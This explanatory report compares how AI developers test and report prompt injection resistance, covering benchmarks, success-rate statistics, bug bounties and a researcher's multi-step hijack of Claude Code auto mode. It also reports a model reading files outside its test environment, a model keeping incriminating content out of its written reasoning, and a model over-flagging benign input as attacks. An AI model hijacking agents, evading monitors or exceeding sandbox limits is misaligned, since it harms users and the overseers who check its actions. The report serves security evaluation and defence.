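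The table only weakly supports crowding out. The Fable 5.1 card has 11 more pages on dangerous-capability evaluations than the Sonnet 5 card, and one fewer on prompt injection. But cards have no page limit, so a longer biology section doesn't have to shorten other sections.

The prompt injection sections are also shorter for other reasons. The Opus 5 section is 3 pages shorter than Sonnet 5's, and 2 of the missing pages described the live bug bounty, which has no heading of its own in the July or September card. Good results also take less explaining, and according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic used to test Opus 5.

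At OpenAI, the contrast is much greater. The GPT-6 Astra card devotes 23 pages to alignment and 28 to monitorability, which together is about 25 times the space it gives prompt injection. Monitorability concerns how well overseers can detect misbehaviour, for instance by reading the model's written reasoning. That section is long because OpenAI had found a problem. The model was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

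OpenAI then moved the preparedness assessment near the front in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November. The section numbers given in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), place jailbreak tests inside that assessment, whereas the September card had them next to prompt injection. OpenAI may only have moved some text, but someone counting by main headings might conclude that it had shifted work from security to dangerous capabilities.

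Anthropic's November card, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, still covers prompt injection in section 5.2. Much can also depend on the card's short section about AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputes Anthropic's decision that the model stayed below the risk threshold for AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, which tests how well AI handles long tasks, that AI was making research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly as much as 3 times. Since one of Anthropic's tests for the threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, a small change in that estimate could alter the decision.

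### Four companies and their prompt injection results

In spring 2026, VentureBeat, a technology news site, compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had published about prompt injection. No two companies had measured it the same way. Several entries in the comparison have since changed.

| Company | What VentureBeat found | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tests on four surfaces with an adaptive attacker, plus a one-week live bug bounty (Claude Opus 4.8) | The Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 cards still cover coding, computer use and browsers, but have no separate section on a live bounty |
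| OpenAI | A test of known attacks on one surface, connectors to other services (GPT-5.5) | OpenAI dropped the connectors test and now uses an automated attacker and an outside evaluation (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | A claim of greater resistance, without a figure (Gemini 3) | Google has published a card for a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Meta | No card for a closed model, only tests of its protective software on a public benchmark | Meta has published cards for three models called Muse |

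VentureBeat gave Anthropic credit for publishing a figure that looked bad. Before safeguards were added, an attacker hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser on 31.5% of attempts. The other three companies had released nothing comparable. OpenAI reported 0.963 for GPT-5.5, but that was the share of known attacks the model resisted, on a different surface, so the two figures cannot be used to judge which model was safer. Penalising Anthropic for the 31.5% would reward companies for publishing less.

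The companies also reported worse results differently. Anthropic stated that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in coding. OpenAI's score fell from 0.998 for an earlier model, but the company did not describe this as a decline.

Anthropic again reported mixed results in September. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection evaluation, but was in some circumstances more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions.

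OpenAI's entry has changed the most. The company retired the connectors test because recent models were scoring close to the maximum. It replaced the test with attacks generated by GPT-Red, an automated red-teaming agent, and worked with the security company Gray Swan on an outside evaluation. The two pages in the GPT-6 Astra card therefore cover harder tests than the one behind GPT-5.5's single score. VentureBeat also listed only a biology bounty for OpenAI, although the company pays for some reports of prompt injection.

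Google's documents came closest to the pattern critics describe. Google's policy on severe risks, the Frontier Safety Framework, requires a separate report. For Gemini 3, that report described red-teaming in several areas of dangerous capability, but prompt injection was not among them. The model's launch materials offered only a general assurance about prompt injection, with no figures.

Meta had published figures on how well its protective software, LlamaFirewall, blocked attacks across the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark. Developers who install LlamaFirewall can use these figures, but they do not measure how a Meta model behaves inside a particular product.

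A wider range of companies now publishes cards. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of these documents, covers 28 models from nine developers. Besides Meta's three, it includes Grok 4.6 from xAI and the Chinese models Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. But OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of the 28, so general claims about what "AI companies" report are often claims about these two. A developer may also publish a card without having tested for prompt injection.

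VentureBeat advises buyers to treat a surface as untested if the supplier has published no figure for it. That is prudent when choosing a product, but it would be a mistake when measuring a company's effort, because the company may have run the test and kept the result private.

### What do outside testers examine?

Companies run most of these tests themselves, but they bring in outsiders too. The topics they ask outsiders to examine also indicate their priorities, regardless of how long the system card is.

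METR's work on Claude Opus 5.5 shows how narrow such an assignment can be. METR (2026) set out to assess two claims: that the model would now dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and that AI had already done so while the model was in development. It did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies or to assess the model's alignment. METR worked under an unpaid agreement. It wrote the first draft of the summary, which Anthropic could then review and edit, and METR approved the final version.

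The headings and summaries of recent system cards, and reviews by VentureBeat, The Decoder and Mowshowitz, support at least two classifications: the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and Apollo Research is an outside evaluator.

| Subject | Assignments | Who examined which model |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | 3 | METR: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Biology | 1 | Dyno Therapeutics: two tests for Sonnet 5 |
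| Skill at cyberattack | 1 | UK AI Security Institute: Opus 5 |
| Alignment and monitorability | 6 | UK AI Security Institute: Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra (one assignment on each subject), GPT-6.2, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2; Apollo Research: GPT-6 Astra |
| Prompt injection | 5 | Gray Swan: Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra; external red teaming: Sonnet 5, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |

In this tally, outsiders had five assignments on prompt injection and five on dangerous capabilities. They also tested the cyber safeguards of Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, which concerns jailbreaks. Alignment had the most assignments, as it had the most pages.

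The assignments differ in how independent they are. METR reached its own conclusion about a disputed claim, while Gray Swan often supplied testing tools. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used Gray Swan's automated attack tool and a benchmark that Gray Swan had developed with the UK AI Security Institute. An outside benchmark makes it harder for a company to choose easy attacks, but it does not give outsiders control over which products, permissions and settings to test.

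Readers can also overestimate how much outside evaluators checked. In its announcement of Opus 5.5, Anthropic names METR and Frontier Design as testers, and shortly afterwards describes the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. METR's assignment did not cover that comparison.

A tester may still notice something outside the assignment. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment and read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low severity and reported it in the system card.

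### What page counts leave out

A page may represent a few hours of computing or months of work. The RNA test in the Sonnet 5 card fills about 4 pages, but the comparison required 57 specialists. The same test appears in the next two cards in the table, and if Anthropic reused the human results, those later pages took far less work. Mowshowitz reports that the biology evaluation for Mythos 5.2 included 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another 16 in one about rare earths. Graders then assessed the reports. An automated prompt injection test can fill as many pages without any human participants.

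Page counts understate some expensive work. OpenAI now monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools, and describes the computing cost as significant. The card's overview summarises this monitoring in one paragraph.

The length of a section is also a poor guide to how conclusive its test is. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card has 2 pages on whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. A version without safeguards scored within the range for one of the company's thresholds, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated people as targets. A short section can be more informative if the attacks it reports are realistic.

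Even so, brevity sometimes leaves readers less informed. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, calls OpenAI's card "stingy" after reading Anthropic's much longer ones, and says it reveals relatively little about what is going on. His complaint is about the whole card, so OpenAI's short treatment of prompt injection partly reflects how the company writes. Comparing the space given to different subjects within one company's card is therefore safer than comparing the pages two companies give to the same subject.

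A section of a system card can shrink because the danger it covers has grown. Anthropic explains in the Opus 5 card that once a model has passed a threshold and the necessary safeguards are in place, its exact level of capability matters less, so the company may discuss it in less detail. A shorter weapons section could therefore mean that Anthropic no longer doubts that its models could help with weapons.

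Companies also put some material in other documents. Anthropic publishes separate Risk Reports, which cover all its current models and explain its safeguards in depth, while a system card mainly describes what a new model changes. Google publishes a Frontier Safety Framework report. These documents concentrate on severe risks, so counting only the system cards understates how much both companies write about catastrophic risks. But companies also publish security work elsewhere, such as OpenAI's articles on prompt injection, so adding only the risk reports would overstate the share devoted to catastrophic risks.

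A reader's impression of OpenAI's priorities would depend heavily on which of its autumn 2026 documents they counted. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October 7, has a section on prompt injection, as does *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26 for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published four days later for a model meant for the life sciences, includes eight named tests of biological and chemical capability.

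New products can also arrive after the main card. On September 29, almost four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. An agent that works continuously may process more untrusted text than a chatbot that waits for questions, so a release-day count would miss information that matters for security.

Finally, a system card describes a model, while many security flaws, including some of those behind EchoLeak, are in the software around it. A company's product engineers could find and fix dozens of these flaws without the work appearing in any system card.

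## How is resistance to prompt injection tested, and what do the numbers show?

Anthropic has published attack success rates from 0.19% to 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 running without added safeguards. The tests differed in who wrote the attacks, which surface they used and what the testers counted as one trial, so a rate means little without these details.

Testers almost always give the model an ordinary task, such as summarising a mailbox or fixing some code, and plant a malicious instruction in something it will read along the way. They then check whether the model carried out the instruction, for instance by sending private data to the attacker. Getting good attacks is harder than running the test.

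### Fixed sets of known attacks

The cheapest method is to collect attacks once and run them unchanged against each new model. OpenAI's old connectors test worked this way.

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute built a harder collection of attacks called Agent Red Teaming (ART). Thousands of people refined attacks in an online arena against the models then available, and Gray Swan kept a subset that worked on several models. Anthropic ran these attacks in 19 scenarios and reported the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Claude models had scored close to perfect for several releases, so Anthropic dropped ART in the summer of 2026.

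Its replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It has 28 scenarios in coding, computer use (operating a desktop by looking at the screen and clicking) and tool use. In each, the attacker tries to cause irreversible harm, such as a leak of private data or an unintended payment. The attacks came from a competition, and the organisers kept 1,130 that also worked well on models other than the one their author had targeted. Anthropic reports the chance of success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

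A set of attacks chosen because they transfer across models is good for comparing models, since it doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities. For the same reason, it leaves out attacks tailored to a single product. A fixed set also becomes less useful over time, because developers can train against familiar patterns.

### Adaptive attackers

To address this problem, Anthropic mainly uses Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that searches for attacks, learns from the results and uses ideas from human attackers. Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, for a total of 8,000 attempts across the 40 coding scenarios and 2,800 across the 14 computer-use scenarios. Anthropic publishes each result with and without "probes", which inspect the text coming back from a web page, file or program before the model acts on it.

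Shade developed its attacks for the coding test against earlier models, and Anthropic then ran them on the latest ones. The test is therefore closer to a fixed set of attacks than the "adaptive" heading in the system card suggests. In the computer-use test, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the test cases.

To test browser use, Anthropic has 129 web environments that it keeps out of training. Each contains attacks by professional red-teamers, who get 10 attempts per environment. Anthropic chose environments in which the model always sees the planted text. In ordinary use, an assistant will never open many of the pages that attackers have prepared, so the attack success rate in this test is higher than the share of real attacks that would succeed. Real attackers also don't know exactly how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts may give them away.

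### Live contests with prizes

For the Sonnet 5 card, Gray Swan ran a week-long live contest in which people attacked current models directly for prizes. It had 11 new scenarios: four in tool use, four in coding and three in computer use. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking. Each could submit only one successful attack per scenario against each model, so no one could earn more by repeating a single trick.

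Anthropic reports that 0.19% of the unique attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, and the same share succeeded against Opus 4.8. The rate was 3.08% for GPT-5.5, 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 14.29% for the weakest model in the contest. Claude was tested without the protections in Anthropic's products, while the other companies' models were tested as their customers get them, possibly with safeguards. If this difference affected the results, it favoured the other companies' models.

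These rates look very low partly because they include every failed attempt. A contestant who breaks a scenario on the 500th attempt has a success rate of only 0.2%. A customer would want to know how many of the 11 scenarios contestants eventually broke, and how long that took.

When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card in July, it was still setting up the contest for that model.

| Test | Scenarios | Attempts | Safeguards on Claude | Scoring unit |
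|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART (fixed attacks) | 19 | 1, 10 or 100 | Off | Chance of at least one success |
| IPI (fixed attacks) | 28 | 1, 10 or 15 | Off | Chance of at least one success |
| Shade, coding | 40 | 200 per scenario | Off, then probes on | Share of attempts; share of scenarios |
| Shade, computer use | 14 | 200 per scenario | Off, then probes on | Share of attempts; share of scenarios |
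| Browser | 129 | 10 per scenario | Off, then on | Share of attempts; share of scenarios |
| Live contest | 11 | As many as contestants made in a week | Off | Share of unique attacks |

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so the success rate of a single attempt understates the danger. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. The attempt then fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one tells you nothing about the next, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

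1 − (1 − p)^k

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. With p = 0.047, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 99% chance in a hundred. The benchmark's measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, so the formula is close at ten attempts but much too high at a hundred.

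The same thing happens with newer models.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8, IPI | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
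| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The measured rate is always lower because some scenarios are more vulnerable than others. Suppose that 37% of scenarios are immune however often the attacker tries, and that each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. On average, a single attempt succeeds 4.7% of the time. Ten attempts succeed in 34% of scenarios, and a hundred succeed in 63%, because by then an attack has succeeded in nearly every vulnerable scenario. These figures nearly match those measured for Opus 4.5. Real scenarios surely don't divide so neatly, but variation between them is enough to explain the gap.

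In the computer-use tests of Opus 5, an extreme case, Shade succeeded in 15 of its 2,800 attempts, or 0.54%. All 15 successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If the successes had fallen at random, we would expect about nine scenarios to have at least one, by the formula. For a customer whose work resembles the one bad scenario, the 0.54% average greatly understates the risk.

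An attacker who studies why one attempt failed may also do much better on the next, in which case the formula gives too low a figure. If the service notices the failures and blocks the account or web address, later attempts are less likely to succeed. The formula is therefore a useful first estimate when neither of these happens.

Many attackers don't need to keep trying against one victim. They can put an instruction on a public web page and wait for thousands of assistants to read it. If 10,000 assistants read it and the average success rate is 0.2%, the expected number of hijacked assistants is 20. An instruction that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on the others, so the actual number could be anything from zero to thousands, but this doesn't change the expected number.

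### What changed in a year

At the end of 2025, Anthropic tested browser use with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reported that 8.0% of the attacks Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded when the model had no added safeguards. The original safeguards lowered that rate only slightly, to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%.

Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted prompt injection far better in a coding environment than in a graphical interface. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts failed in the coding environment. In the graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without safeguards and still 57.1% of the time with them.

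Anthropic changed its browser test between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, so their rates of 8.0% and, in May, 31.5% are not directly comparable. On the same 129 environments used for Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6, an earlier and smaller model, had a rate of 50.7%. The safeguards had also improved. VentureBeat gives a rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with the May safeguards. Anthropic then introduced newer ones and in June reported a rate of 0.08%, or one success in 1,290 attempts.

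By July, Anthropic had results on the same tests for four current models. The figures below are for models that reason before acting, a process Anthropic calls "thinking".

| Model | IPI, within 15 attempts | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Browser with newer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 0% |
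| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 0% |

More capable models were not always more resistant to prompt injection. Mythos 5 is much stronger than Sonnet 5 at cyberattacks and AI research, yet in a browser without safeguards, attackers hijacked it about 32 times as often. In computer use, they hijacked Sonnet 5 more often. A buyer therefore can't infer a model's resistance in one environment from its resistance in another.

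Thinking made no consistent difference either. It raised the browser rate for Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5%, but lowered the coding rate from 17.44% to 7.03%.

With safeguards on, all 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 in the browser failed, and so did another 1,290 with thinking turned off. By the formula for repeated attempts, a true success rate of 0.23% would still produce no successes in 1,290 independent attempts one time in twenty. But the testers made ten attempts in each environment, and those ten are not independent. If we count only the 129 environments, as many as 2.3% of similar environments could be vulnerable. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested.

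As The Decoder points out, the 0% depends on the safeguards in Anthropic's own products. Without them, Opus 5 had an attack success rate of 3.70%, with successful attacks in 11 of the 129 environments. According to VentureBeat, companies that build their own products on Anthropic's API don't get the full set of safeguards, so they should plan around the 3.70% rate.

OpenAI's results have also improved, but they vary widely depending on how the attack reaches the model. NeuralTrust, a security supplier, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 on attacks through connectors and 0.910 on attacks through function calls, in which a model sends a request to other software and reads the result. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often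 when it came through tools and outside content. The poisoned email is outside content, so a good score for chat would not show that the office worker is protected from it.

In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect prompt injections and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna 95.80%. These figures come from *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 on OpenAI's card. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, at 99.79%. If OpenAI used the same test for all three, attacks on Sol succeeded about 14 times as often as attacks on Astra, and attacks on Luna 20 times as often.

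ChatGPT's free users get Luna, so the difference fits the idea that paying customers receive better security. OpenAI's cheaper models also did worse on the IPI benchmark, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. But the difference may have nothing to do with who pays. Smaller models may just be easier to fool, although Sonnet 5 is a counterexample in the browser.

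AI companies have made good progress on prompt injection, a supposedly neglected subject. Between May and July, Anthropic cut the success rate of browser attacks on its Opus models without safeguards by almost 90%, and it replaced one benchmark that had become too easy for its models. OpenAI likewise says in its account of GPT-Red, its automated attacker, that its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests. Dangerous-capability evaluations may still have crowded out some of this work, since the companies might have moved faster with more people. But the progress is evidence against the stronger claim that they ignore prompt injection while they study weapons.

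Schneier (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The first claim is less certain than the second. One reader replied under the post that the paper Schneier cites concerns jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might be able to separate trusted from untrusted text.

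### Figures that cannot be compared

OpenAI reports the share of attacks that a model resisted, so 97.13% becomes an attack success rate of 2.87%. That rate still can't be compared with the 0.56% for Opus 5 in coding, because the two companies used different attacks and tasks.

Opus 4.5's 63% and Opus 5's 2.0% also come from different benchmarks, and the first figure is for a hundred attempts while the second is for fifteen, so they don't show that the risk fell more than thirtyfold. A fair comparison needs the same test, such as the one on which the figure fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

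Comparisons between companies on the IPI benchmark are better, but still imperfect. The best model from outside Anthropic was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts, eight times the rate for Opus 5. Anthropic tested the Claude models without safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had some, so the real difference between the models may be larger. On the other hand, Anthropic helped to build the benchmark and reported the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 don't belong in the ranking, because the contestants who wrote the attacks had tried them on those models.

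Counting successes by attempt or by scenario can lead to opposite conclusions. With probes on, Shade's success rate against Mythos 5 in coding fell from 0.45% to 0.41% of attempts, but the number of scenarios in which it succeeded at least once rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The small number of successes probably explains this, but a company could make the probes look useful or harmful by publishing only one of the two figures.

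None of these rates counts false alarms. An assistant that treated every email as an attack would score perfectly but be useless. Some of the Anthropic staff who tried Sonnet 5 before release found it oversensitive to suspected prompt injection, and OpenAI's newer models reportedly sometimes mistook obstacles in alignment tests for injection attacks. A more informative test would measure how much legitimate work each model completes while resisting attacks.

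### Claude Code and the result of 0.00%

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask for permission before many actions. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, while probes scan incoming text for planted instructions.

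Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change on the grounds that people screen permission requests poorly. Users approve 97% of them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic's research supplier replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers got worse as they reviewed more requests, catching about 5% of the dangerous commands after 50 or more.

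Anthropic commissioned a test of resistance to prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, which wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic and ran each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Fable 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding agent with automatic review, attempts succeeded 5.83% of the time. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since updated that review system, and that the test did not include the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

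This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it appears. When Trajectory Labs ran the latest Claude models with no added safeguards, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so auto mode had almost nothing left to block. If that average covers the same three models, it comes to two successes in 2,160 attempts. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, which means nobody had adapted them to the product under test. Anthropic presents this as a strength, since all the tested models faced unfamiliar attacks.

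In another test from the same announcement, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Apollo Research designed the attacks to find the classifier's weak points, so 7% is not an estimate of its miss rate in ordinary use. But the misses are a reason to read the 0.00% narrowly, as the result of a strong model and several safeguards together against one particular set of attacks.

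### Rehberger's test

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), attacked the product itself. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* describes how a request to summarise a web page could end with the attacker's code running on the user's computer. The attack succeeded in 60 to 80% of runs.

The page led Claude to download some files, including a program for reading them. Claude refused to run that program and wrote its own, which then ran malicious code hidden among the other files. The page never told Claude to do anything obviously harmful, and each step was a reasonable way to finish the task, so a filter had little to recognise as an attacker's instruction.

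The sample was very small. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in three of five and four of five. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate for the main attack anywhere between about 15% and 95%, but not with a rate near zero. Rehberger described his results as representative of a motivated attack but not comprehensive, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

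Two weeks earlier, *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) had reported success against Opus 5 in auto mode in 6 of 10 trials. According to the post, the classifier is designed to see the actions Claude proposes but not the text that comes back, because that text could contain instructions aimed at the classifier. This blocks one route of attack, but it also means the classifier has to judge an action without seeing the material that prompted it.

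The 0.00% and the 60 to 80% can both be correct. Trajectory Labs estimated how often a range of ready-made attacks succeed. Rehberger built one attack for one product and measured how reliably the finished version worked. His percentage leaves out any earlier versions that failed, which a live contest would have counted. Trajectory Labs also measured success by irreversible harm, such as stolen data or fraud, while Rehberger measured it by whether his code opened the calculator, a customary and harmless way to show that an attacker could have run another program.

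The commissioned test is the better guide to a user's risk from mass attacks written for other models and left on the web. Rehberger's figure is more relevant to a company that a skilled attacker has singled out. It is also relevant to mass attacks, since anyone can copy a reliable method until Anthropic blocks it.

When auto mode became the default, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described Anthropic as really confident in it. After Rehberger's post, Willison called him one of the most credible researchers on prompt injection. He also pointed out that in a few runs, auto mode stopped Claude from shutting down the harmful code, which means a safeguard that blocks destructive actions can also block a clean-up.

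Readers of Anthropic's Opus 5 card should have been cautious about Claude Code. The 0% result in the card was for browser use. In the coding test, with probes on but without the auto-mode classifier, Shade succeeded at least once in 4 of the 40 scenarios. Adding the classifier may well have lowered that number, but Anthropic did not report results with both safeguards on in the card.

### Anthropic's reply

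Rehberger reported the attack to Anthropic, which told him the product was working as designed. According to Crosley, the company closed the report as "Informative", a label that usually means no fix is planned. In Rehberger's paraphrase, quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic offers auto mode for convenience, with a best-effort classifier that does not guarantee security. Anthropic did not comment publicly at the time.

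That position is consistent with the caveats in the August announcement, where Anthropic wrote that auto mode does not eliminate risk and advised people to review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves. It fits less well with the headline result of zero successful attacks, which many readers probably took as a statement about security. Anthropic could reasonably say that auto mode is safer than a bored person approving commands, and its experiment supports that, at least for plainly dangerous commands. But each step of Rehberger's attack looked harmless, and the experiment did not test whether people or auto mode would do better against such steps.

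Rehberger concludes that auto mode is no substitute for running the agent in an isolated environment and watching what it does. Like limiting an assistant's privileges, as David C advises, this protection doesn't depend on any reported attack success rate.

Programmers can follow this advice fairly easily because many already test on isolated machines. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. Many people who use those apps for email and documents have never set up an isolated environment, and they will depend much more on the classifier.

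## What do bug bounties pay for, and what do they leave out?

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report on Claude Code without promising a fix. Decisions like this also affect other flaws, because outside researchers have the most reason to look for problems that a company will pay for. A system card covers tests the company chose to run itself, while its bug bounty rules are evidence of what it wants outsiders to find and roughly what each discovery is worth to it.

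### OpenAI's three kinds of programme

OpenAI's oldest bounty is for ordinary security flaws, such as a bug that lets someone access data without permission. It rewarded 409 of these flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The top reward is $100,000, up from $20,000 in 2023, according to *OpenAI's New Safety Program* on the technology site Greverse.

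On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a public Safety Bug Bounty for harms that may not count as conventional security vulnerabilities. It covers text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The poisoned email would qualify if the attack worked at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also pays for reports of agents that perform forbidden actions on its website at scale, leaks of proprietary information about its models' reasoning, and ways to evade account bans. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that rewards go up to $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems submitted with clear recommendations for fixing them.

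Jailbreaks are outside this programme, but OpenAI pays for some biological ones in private bounties. In April 2026 it offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, meaning one prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's biosafety questions from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* places all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a confidentiality agreement. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) made the bio bounty permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Researchers still have to apply and sign the agreement.

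OpenAI has expanded its bounties quickly. When the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared AI companies in July 2025, the only OpenAI entry it listed was a one-off scheme that gave safety researchers early access to models, with no announced payments.

### Anthropic's two programmes

Anthropic began paying for universal jailbreaks earlier, in August 2024, when it invited researchers to attack an unreleased safety system and offered up to $15,000 per jailbreak. It accepted only repeatable flaws that could consistently produce a variety of harmful answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours in this first bounty trying to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions.

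In a February 2025 challenge, 339 participants tried to get past classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. Only one team used a true universal jailbreak, while another used a borderline universal jailbreak and the other two used several separate jailbreaks.

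Anthropic's maximum bounty was $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by 2026, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. Researchers enter by application or invitation and sign a confidentiality agreement.

Anthropic's separate public security bounty covers only vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code, according to its policy of May 7, 2026. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which people can report by email instead. The policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name. An injection that exploits a bug in Claude Code's permission checks would presumably qualify, but one that only gets the model to follow its instructions might count as an issue with "model content and responses".

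Anthropic also excludes some Claude Code behaviour from the programme. When a user turns on a mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude can change files that other software may then run. Anthropic considers this the user's responsibility, so it doesn't treat it as a vulnerability. It gave Rehberger a similar reason in its reply about auto mode, a different feature. But Anthropic made auto mode the default three months after it published this policy, and it is harder to hold users responsible for a setting they did not choose.

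### Who has to be the victim?

Google and Microsoft mostly decide whether to pay for a reported attack based on who it harms. Under Google's (2023) criteria, a prompt injection qualified if it was invisible to the victim and changed their account or assets, but a jailbreak in the researcher's own session did not qualify.

Google kept much the same distinction when it launched a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but Google does pay for attacks that change a victim's account or leak their data, including attacks that start with a prompt injection. The top base reward is $20,000, for altering a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Gemini. A bonus for a good report can raise this to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's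 *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

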